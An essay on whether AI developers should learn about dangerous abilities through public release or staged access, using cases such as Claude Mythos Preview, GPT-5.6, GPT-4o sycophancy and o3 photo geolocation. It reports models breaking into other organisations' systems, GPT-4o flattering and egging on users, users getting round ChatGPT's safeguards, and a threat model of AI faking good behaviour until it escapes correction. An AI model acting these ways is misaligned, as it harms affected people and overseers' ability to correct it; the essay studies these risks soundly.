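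A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so how dangerous it is depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws it finds. Suppose a new model lets anyone find a certain flaw within a day. If the program's maker issues a repair on Tuesday and every customer installs it that evening, an attacker who finds the flaw on Wednesday gains nothing. But a hospital that takes six months to install the repair remains vulnerable until then. Withdrawing the model helps only a little, because attackers can still use the flaws they have already found.

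AI models have broken into the systems of other organisations besides Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's models also hacked the Australian government. Anthropic found four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said it paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and announced new security procedures. These errors were serious, but the companies were able to study them and respond. An attack that cut off a country's electricity in winter could do irreversible harm before anyone had time to respond.

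Help with a biological weapon could fail all four conditions. Bostrom feared a virus that combined high mortality with a long delay before symptoms appear. The first clear sign of such an attack might be an outbreak that had already spread widely. People also can't count on medicine to protect them. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all of the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

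The mousepox researchers made a dangerous discovery they had not foreseen, but did so fairly safely because the virus does not affect people. But scientists suspected that a similar change to human smallpox would make it deadlier, and the research soon appeared in the open scientific literature. Researchers can therefore learn a great deal by studying a danger in a contained setting, but publishing their findings is much harder to reverse.

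A defender of release can fairly point out that an attacker who gets advice from a model still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult work, which gives suppliers and the police some chance to intervene. The first dangerous conversation may therefore come long before the first attack. But the developer may not recognise the conversation as dangerous, especially if it did not know that the model could help. The developer would then be relying on other people to stop an attack that its release had made easier.

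Whether developers can learn from a model that resists their control depends on how powerful the model is. If a weak model disobeys an instruction, its developer can study the failure and try again. A stronger model might hide its behaviour until no one could stop it. Unlike most errors, this one could leave people unable to correct it, which is why Yudkowsky expects no second attempt. The harm could also begin during internal use, before any public release.

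### What the two sides agree on

Supporters of iterative deployment mostly accept that some first uses would be intolerable. In October 2026 Altman told a Politico podcast that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He said he would not trade those benefits for a world without major hacks or scams, because people would do far more good than harm with AI. But he excluded catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*).

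OpenAI's written policy similarly provides for limiting risky models to trusted users. OpenAI also says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. If it cannot observe a dangerous behaviour in the real world, it will look for safe ways to do so, such as testing models with restricted capabilities in secure environments. Yudkowsky discusses much the same technique but is less confident that it will work.

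The disagreement is more about who should decide and how much access to restrict. Asked how OpenAI's views on regulation differed from those of its competitor Anthropic, Altman said that letting one laboratory hold the technology and share out the gains would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regulator like the one that oversees American aviation, with the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's proposed rules would cover only the most advanced models.

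### The sorting problem

The two sides can therefore agree that developers should release only models whose possible harms are tolerable. But a developer cannot apply this rule to an ability it has not yet discovered, because it cannot tell whether the ability resembles flattery or help with a weapon. Following the rule requires the knowledge that release was supposed to provide.

Altman said that people should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but nobody understands the risks of an unforeseen ability. If OpenAI released only models whose risks it understood, it would have less need to learn about those risks from the public.

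Regulating earlier does not avoid the problem. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that dangerous abilities may become apparent only after deployment. It cites users who got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing, and notes that extra training or new tools can bring out abilities in a model that has already passed its tests. It therefore proposes that governments decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. But governments would then have to judge systems before they exist, with even less evidence than a developer has when testing a finished model.

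The problem also affects people who favour caution. *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky's 1979 letter written after Three Mile Island, argues that people can anticipate a danger only through experience or theory: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Theory can supply an endless list of possible disasters, most of which will never happen. Someone who refuses to release any model that might have a dangerous unknown ability therefore has no obvious reason to release even a weak one.

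Wildavsky wanted to guard in advance against the most likely and most dangerous possibilities and rely on resilience for the rest. That division is sensible if people can tell which possibilities are the most dangerous.

He also objected to adding extra caution for severe outcomes, arguing that a proper assessment already multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity, so adding caution afterwards counts the severity twice. This argument works when the probabilities are reliable, but nobody has reliable probabilities for an ability that nobody has thought of. An irreversible disaster may also prevent people from making later corrections, and an assessment that counts only the immediate damage leaves out that harm.

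### Limiting the damage without knowing the ability

The best answer to the sorting problem is that a developer may be able to put an upper limit on how bad a surprise could be without knowing what the surprise is. An engineer who knows how much energy a battery stores knows the most an explosion could release, even if she can't predict how the battery will fail. Similarly, nobody needed a full list of GPT-2's abilities to know that it was too weak in general to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

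This answer works well for weak models. It also explains how OpenAI could reasonably release a model with unknown abilities while refusing to accept catastrophic risks, because Altman's "bounded risks" can include risks that the company doesn't fully understand. But the answer becomes less convincing as models become more capable. A general-purpose model good enough to break into other organisations' computer systems is no longer too weak to cause serious harm. At that level, the developer can conclude from the same reasoning that a catastrophe is possible, but cannot tell whether the model could cause one.

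General ability is also an imperfect guide to particular skills. A model may have poor common sense and still be excellent at one step that an attacker finds difficult. Skills can also appear abruptly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3. An attacker may bring expertise the model lacks, or connect it to better tools a year after release. The developer therefore has to estimate what the model could do with a skilled user and future software, which is much harder than testing the model by itself.

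Yudkowsky raises a further challenge, which is that a model's general level of capability may be a poor guide to how it will behave when it becomes more capable. He expects some problems not to appear in weaker models, and others to return after developers have apparently fixed them. For example, an AI might begin to fake good behaviour only once it can deceive its developers. Another problem might appear only when an AI sees a real chance to replace the people in charge of it.

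Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems of controlling a superintelligence will first appear after this kind of deception does. He gets this figure by assuming that deception appears about as early as the average problem, so it shouldn't count as a measurement. But his argument doesn't depend on the figure, because a developer that has seen only honest mistakes from weaker models cannot safely conclude that a stronger model's mistakes will all be honest too.

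Researchers can try to produce such problems early, in models too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky thinks this will help only if they foresee the right problems, create them, and find solutions that still work in stronger models. He doubts they can do this for every dangerous problem. Even partial success would be useful, though, since it would leave fewer problems for the first critical try.

People have already thought of many of the worst harms from misuse. Bostrom listed engineered viruses in 2002, and a developer does not need a public release to learn that help with making one would be dangerous. It can test a model for the skills that such an attack would require, even if it cannot predict every way of combining them. It still does not know in advance whether the model has those skills or whether the tests will find them. The third premise, that a model could have a catastrophic ability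 without its developer knowing, therefore depends heavily on the quality of testing before release.

### People who did not agree to the experiment

A separate complaint is that the harm, even if small, can fall on people who did not choose to use the new model, such as the school whose name appears on fraudulent letters and the parents who receive them. If the developer describes the release as a way to learn, these people can reasonably say that the developer has made them subjects of an experiment.

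In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of any technology with little practical experience behind it as a social experiment. He quotes a 2007 European report in which experts objected to citizens "routinely being enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects".

Medical researchers usually deal with this by asking each participant for informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this rule does not transfer well to technology. A developer often cannot identify everyone its product might affect. Even if it could, requiring each person's consent would let one individual block something of great benefit to everybody else. People also cannot give informed consent to dangers nobody knows about, including those from unforeseen abilities.

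He therefore draws on the wider principles of medical ethics, which concern avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. From these he derives 16 conditions for a responsible experiment on society:

- **Avoiding harm:** the experimenters have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. They monitor the results while addressing privacy, can and will stop or change course, and contain the risks as far as reasonably possible. They increase the scale gradually, keep the technology flexible enough to avoid locking society into it, and do not weaken society's resilience.
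- **Doing good:** people can reasonably expect social benefits, and everyone involved knows who is responsible for what.
- **Respecting autonomy:** the people affected have information about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- **Justice:** vulnerable people are exempt, have extra protection or gain particular benefits. The burdens and benefits are fair, and the experimenters reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it.

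Van de Poel calls this list a first attempt. It leaves room for learning by release, since he would allow experiments with unknown dangers if the experimenters meet conditions such as these. He draws on Wildavsky, doubts that prediction can remove all surprises, and warns that unlikely but thrilling disasters can distract people from more important problems.

A typical public release of a closed model meets some of these conditions. The developer can monitor use and shut the model down, and people can reasonably expect benefits. It does worse on autonomy, because users can stop using the model but a stranger cannot opt out of the risk that someone will use it against them. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, and other executives signed an agreement on voluntary standards at the White House. The agreement gives the government some involvement, but it is not democratic approval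 of a particular release.

Holding a model back also affects people who had no say. Altman argues that severe restrictions would deny people the benefits of AI and control over their own future. Wildavsky similarly thought the relevant question was who would bear which risks, since doing nothing has risks too. This is a good reason to reject a rule that requires everyone's consent, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide alone, because the people who would lose from delay have as much claim to a say as those who would lose from release.

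Van de Poel's first condition is especially demanding for a company that releases a model in order to learn. The company must first exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning, such as laboratory and field tests. If it then releases the model, it must increase the scale gradually, so that an early mistake harms fewer people and the company can learn from it before exposing more. For an ability that is dangerous on first use, even a small trial may be too large if it includes the wrong person, so the company must also choose the first users carefully.

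## The middle course of widening access in stages

A developer can choose its first users carefully and still learn from how they use the model. Supporters of staged access agree with OpenAI that developers learn things from use that tests miss, and with the critics that even the first instance of some uses would be intolerable. They would add users only as evidence of safety accumulates.

An example with invented numbers shows how giving partners access first can reduce risk. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use a model for a catastrophic attack if it could help. A public of 100 million would contain about 1,000 such people. Among 5,000 staff at partner organisations, the expected number is 0.05, even before background checks. The developer also learns less, but this loss is smaller than the reduction in risk. If each of those 5,000 people holds 100 conversations, they have about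 a 39% chance of triggering a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations, compared with 1% for the team with 10,000 test conversations. This assumes that partners use the model in as many different ways as the public would, which they generally don't.

### What the developer decides at each stage

Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out the approach in 2023. In their scheme, a developer makes a series of decisions, each with more evidence than the last.

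The developer first decides whether to train the model at all. It studies weaker models for early warnings and can delay the training, change its methods or train something smaller. Once a model exists, the developer decides whether its own staff may use it. The paper suggests that even internal use, for example as a programming assistant, could require testing for dangerous abilities first. Before any outside release, the developer combines its own tests with the findings of external researchers and independent auditors. A small release then provides evidence for deciding whether to make a larger one. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and designs new tests based on what it sees.

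A developer can grant partial access to a model by choosing the number of users, the permitted uses, the tools the model can reach, how many steps it may take by itself, and whether users can train it further. For example, a company could let a thousand chemists question a model without giving the model internet access.

Shevlane and colleagues also propose that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own goals are wrong. The developer would then need very strong controls and very strong evidence of good behaviour before releasing the model. This places the burden of proof on the developer, as Brundage wanted. But Shevlane and colleagues do not say how much evidence justifies each step, and they concede that even a restricted release of a very capable, badly behaved model could be extremely dangerous.

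### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic followed much of this scheme in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

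Anthropic's tests then showed that the model could, without human guidance, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. The company had not trained it for this, but a model that understands code well enough to repair it can also work out how to attack it. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's security team as calling the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

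Nobody had aimed for this ability, but it was not quite unforeseen, because Anthropic already tested its models for hacking skills. Those tests detected the ability but were less good at measuring it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, recall that every public test of attack-building was too easy, so Anthropic had the model search real software for new flaws instead. The company worried most that the model could combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack.

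Harder tests appeared within weeks. ExploitBench tests models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs. Mythos Preview took full control of V8 through 21 of them, and no other model did so through any of them under the same conditions. Given two hours for each of the 898 repaired flaws in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, exploited 15.

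On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic also offered $100 million in credits for using the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

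Anthropic therefore made the decisive discovery before any public release, and before the partners had started work. This counts heavily against the idea that developers need the public to discover a model's most dangerous abilities. However, hacking is unusually easy to test, because an attack either works or fails, and a developer can try it on its own copy of the software without hurting anyone. Testers cannot safely check in the same way whether a model's advice would produce a working biological weapon.

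The decision also depended on the company's judgement. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview from general release.

### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, which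 involved industrial equipment.

Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say how it would perform against good defences.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Glasswing's partners had received this newer version on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore came from a weaker model than the one the partners were using. Staged access relies on evidence from one stage to justify the next, and that evidence can go out of date if the developer keeps training the model in between.

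Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence by combining about fifteen tests, most of which measured skill at building attacks. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some of the sceptics' comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

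Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Its advantage was clearer in judging which flaws were real and serious, partly because it could demonstrate them by building an attack.

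The review supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, because building attacks is the part of hacking that has required the scarcest expertise. It gives less support to the idea that defenders needed this particular model to find flaws in their systems.

### What a few expert partners can and cannot find

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

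The public could not have done most of this work. Partners tested the model on private code and had specialists who could tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake. They also had good reasons to report dangerous results privately, whereas a stranger who discovered the same ability might sell it. Some findings were about the model as well as the software. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, both saw the model combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so they changed which repairs they made first.

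But Glasswing was designed to repair software, and its rules limited what Anthropic could learn about the model. Fifty organisations that may use the model only for security are unlikely to notice that it flatters anxious patients or is unexpectedly good at forging documents. Tests by experts also reveal little about what a beginner could do with the model's help, because experts already know how to do the difficult parts. A developer can recruit other kinds of tester, such as doctors, teachers or novices, but it must first guess which kinds it needs, while a public release also reaches people nobody would have thought to invite.

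Small groups therefore work best for investigating a danger that the developer already suspects. If nobody has thought of the danger, an uneventful month with expert partners is weak evidence that the model is ready for everyone else.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic opened a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after it had restricted Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes two forms of a single underlying model: Claude Fable 5, which was open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group that included Glasswing's partners. If a Fable 5 user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that isn't capable of the most dangerous tasks. The system also does this with some attempts to copy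 Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers.

This design restricts access by ability as well as by person. A novelist and a bank's security team can both use the strong model, but only the security team gets its full help with hacking. This lets Anthropic learn from ordinary public use without giving everyone the abilities it fears most.

Anthropic deliberately made the system too cautious at launch, so some legitimate scientists and security workers also got the weaker model's answers. The company expected these errors to decline as testing continued. Public use is a good way to find such errors, since thousands of honest requests will quickly reveal where a filter is too strict, and each error does little harm.

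The design gives less protection against dangers nobody has foreseen. Its designers can divert only the requests they can recognise as sensitive, so an unexpected ability in some other field would be fully available to every user. Wentworth's home fusion generator illustrates this, because a request for cheap household power would not obviously fall into any restricted category.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said on 2 June that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. The company had tested the new safeguards itself and had outsiders attack them, and passing requests to a weaker model may have solved a problem that training alone had not. Still, outsiders had almost no time to judge what had changed, and later in June the US government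 forced both models off the market.

### GPT-5.6 and a preview that OpenAI did not want

OpenAI began its own staged release on 26 June with GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that about 20 companies received the model at first, all with the government's approval. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI supplied the companies' names and officials gave feedback on them.

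OpenAI believed the model was nearly ready for the public. It judged that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level in its safety rules. The company had also used 700,000 hours of processor time to look for ways around its safeguards, and planned two more weeks of testing by people.

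OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company limited the preview because of a government request. It argues that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders. OpenAI accepted the process as the surest way to reach a wide release within weeks.

That release came on 9 July, after further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. OpenAI had said that a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release new models. In Axios' *Scoop*, a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, saying that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies".

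Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 both went to selected partners first, but for different reasons. Anthropic had found a danger and narrowed access in response. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards were adequate, but the government wanted more time to check. It is unclear what anyone learned about GPT-5.6 in the extra 13 days, so the case is weak evidence that people discover much during a short preview.

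### What the US government asks of developers

The government was still writing its rules when OpenAI launched the preview. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

President Trump went further on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced unreleased models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the order gave three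 agencies 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model".

The order rules out compulsory licensing. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a government test for dangerous abilities is what a compulsory system would need. In early August the leading companies agreed to a review framework that the government did not plan to publish, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

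A second voluntary agreement concerns the companies' own safety practices. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that includes internal controls to monitor what models can do and independent audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms more critically as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". A developer that released a model against its auditors' advice would break its promise, but the accord does not make such a release illegal.

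### Who chooses the partners

Anthropic selected Glasswing's partners itself. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It looked for organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements.

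These criteria protect many people per partner, but they favour large organisations. A town hospital that runs old software would not qualify, although it benefits when a partner repairs a program it uses. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access to the most advanced tools. With about 200 partners, Glasswing had reached well under 1% of them.

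The choice of partners also affects the evidence that outsiders see. Anthropic publishes the results mostly as totals, for the good reason that details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Readers must therefore rely on summaries from the company that built the model and gives its partners free use of it, which makes lukewarm reports such as curl's especially useful.

Critics fear favouritism when officials influence the list. Roytburg and Nolan cite warnings that an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government decide which companies may enter the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order created an approval system that is voluntary in name only, and the Center for American Progress has reached much the same conclusion. The testers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)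 reported in November that officials at the federal testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Published criteria would partly address both complaints, because outsiders could then check whether a company or an official had excluded someone for a reason unrelated to safety.

### Whether delay helps defenders or only rivals

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time. Simon Willison, a software developer who does not work for Anthropic, found this reason persuasive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he expected other models to gain similar abilities before long.

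Delaying wider access helps only if people use the time to repair the flaws the model finds. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them, or 14%.

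That figure understates the progress, because many reports were recent and some maintainers make repairs without announcing them. But Anthropic acknowledges that repairs are a bottleneck. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly, since a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. Users must then install the repair, and a capable model makes any delay more dangerous. Axios reports that in one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public.

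Competition limits how long a company can usefully restrict access to a model. In April, OpenAI was already preparing a similar model for restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic estimated in May and again in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. After that, if Anthropic still restricted its model, it would keep a useful tool from defenders while attackers used other companies' models.

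Explaining the delay can also help rivals. Anthropic could hardly justify withholding the model without publicly describing its capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that publishing such results might encourage investment in offensive programmes or prompt competitors to move faster, citing the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible.

The evidence from Glasswing still supports some delay in releasing hacking skills. Partners found thousands of serious flaws before the public had a comparable model, and each repair that users install protects them against every later model that finds the same flaw. Defenders against a biological weapon have no fix they can install as quickly, so a few months' head start would probably help them much less. A developer might therefore have to restrict a model's biological weapons skills for years, and could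 use Fable 5's design to do so while releasing the rest of the model.

For hacking, the right length of a stage depends on how fast people can fix flaws in software. By convention, the software industry allows 90 days between discovering a flaw and publishing it. Glasswing had 63 days before Fable 5 appeared. The executive order's 30 days would give officials time to examine a model, but would give defenders little time to fix the flaws it could exploit.

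## What public use has revealed that testing had missed

Anthropic asked Glasswing's partners to look for software flaws, and they found thousands. Supporters of public release expect the public to discover things that nobody asked them to look for. Six cases from 2020 to 2026 roughly test that expectation. The relevant facts in each are what the developer already knew, who made the discovery and how soon, who was harmed first, and what the developer then changed.

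### GPT-3 and the players who made it show its working

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the model failed most multiplication problems. In July, about a month after the API opened, some early API users and AI Dungeon players found a way to get better answers. *NN Inner Monologue*, an online essay about the technique, explains that they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. GPT-3 could then solve problems it had failed when asked for the answer directly, an improvement nobody had predicted.

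The essay suggests that one reason is that GPT-3 had no separate memory for half-finished calculations, so it had to guess the answer in one go unless it wrote down the intermediate results. Smaller steps are also easier to get right, which matters because errors compound across steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem about 59% of the time, compared with about 95% if it gets each step right 99% of the time.

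Finding the right prompts took patience. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a hobbyist got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The hobbyist ran two copies of the model in the game AI Dungeon, one to read off the first number and one to keep a running total, and almost quit several times. A reader who pasted the same opening question into the game got a useless reply. A professional tester who got the same reply would have recorded that the model could not do the task.

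This is the best of the six cases for public release because the ability was new to the developer, the people who found it meant no harm, and it turned out to be very valuable. By 2023, developers routinely trained models on step-by-step reasoning. Users found other skills too. Sharif Shameem discovered that GPT-3 could write code for a web page from a plain description of its buttons, according to the same writer's *GPT-3*.

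But the technique was slow to appear in research papers. Those that MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* cites for it date from 2021 and 2022. Researchers may have had the idea independently, since maths teachers have long told pupils to show their working, so it is hard to say how much the hobbyists sped up the research.

The discovery also raises a safety concern, because a prompt that improves a model's reasoning can improve its performance on many tasks at once, including dangerous ones. Any safety test OpenAI had run without the prompt would have underestimated what users could do with GPT-3 a month later. The model was too weak for this to matter much, but a similar discovery about a much stronger model could suddenly make its pre-release tests obsolete.

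### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI had known since at least 2023 that its models could work out where a photograph was taken. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report for a version of GPT-4 that could analyse images, described this as a privacy risk for people who did not want to be found. It added that the model could usually identify the city but nothing more precise.

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released o3, a model that could crop images and search the web while it reasoned. Within two days people were having it guess where their own photographs were taken and sharing the results, as *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025) reported. OpenAI may have started the craze itself, since Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* traces it to an example in the company's announcement.

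*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes one of the more careful early trials. Willison photographed an ordinary house, a road and some hills from a bar in El Granada, a small Californian town. o3 zoomed in on details for nearly seven minutes, then guessed a town about 200 miles away, but gave the right area as its second choice. Willison then realised that o3 had access to his rough location. He removed the embedded data from photographs of Madagascar and Buenos Aires, tried again with those, and still got convincing answers.

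Two days later Willison described a contest between o3 and a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a picture was taken. The player was closer in three of the five rounds, but o3 was so much closer in the other two that it won on points. Informal trials like these show what the model could do at its best but don't measure how often it was wrong.

Willison had also got impressive results from two of Anthropic's Claude models, so o3 was not the first model with this ability. But the public learned from o3 that the ability had become good enough and easy enough for anyone to use. This matters because a stalker can do much more with a victim's street than with their city. There are no well-documented cases of someone using o3 to find a victim, but a stalker would have little reason to reveal the method.

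It is unclear whether the discovery changed anything at OpenAI. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the investigative group Bellingcat later found that two GPT-5 models were less accurate than their predecessors at identifying locations, and that they placed a Dutch beach in France. OpenAI may have deliberately weakened this skill, or the decline may have been unintended.

### Open problems in mathematics

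Outside users of public models began solving open mathematical problems in late 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in a single attempt.

Developers already knew from constant testing that their models were good at mathematics. But an ordinary test needs an answer key, so it contains only problems that somebody has solved. A perfect score shows that a model can match what people have done, but not whether it can go further. To find out, someone has to pick an unsolved problem and recognise a correct solution, which in many branches of mathematics only a few specialists can do. A model with millions of users will reach some of those specialists without the developer having to find them.

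However, a developer can find such mathematical abilities without the public, by hiring mathematicians or by running its model on a list of open problems and having a computer check the proofs. The users' proofs also harmed no one, so the developer had nothing to repair. These discoveries are evidence that users find things a standard test would miss, but they provide little evidence about whether users find dangers.

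### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding good answers, which it judges in several ways at once. In this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

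OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch. Its automatic tests of behaviour gave mostly good results, but none of them measured flattery. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and habits, and those users seemed to like it. Some staff who specialised in judging models by talking to them said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these impressions and launched the update.

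By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short episode reached many people. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health but published no count of people harmed.

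The case partly supports public release, because the public noticed within days what the tests had missed. But OpenAI had already run a small public trial, which produced a misleading result because it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. Adding more users would have made that measurement more precise without correcting the mistake. A different kind of evidence helped after launch, including complaints in people's own words.

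After the episode, OpenAI began to add tests for flattery and said that bad behaviour could now block a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly. OpenAI could have done most of this before April. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had made that work part of the launch checks.

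OpenAI had not expected so many people to rely on ChatGPT for very personal advice. It had seen much less of this a year earlier. Testers inside the company could have measured the flattery, but they could hardly have discovered that users' habits had changed.

### Espionage with Claude Code

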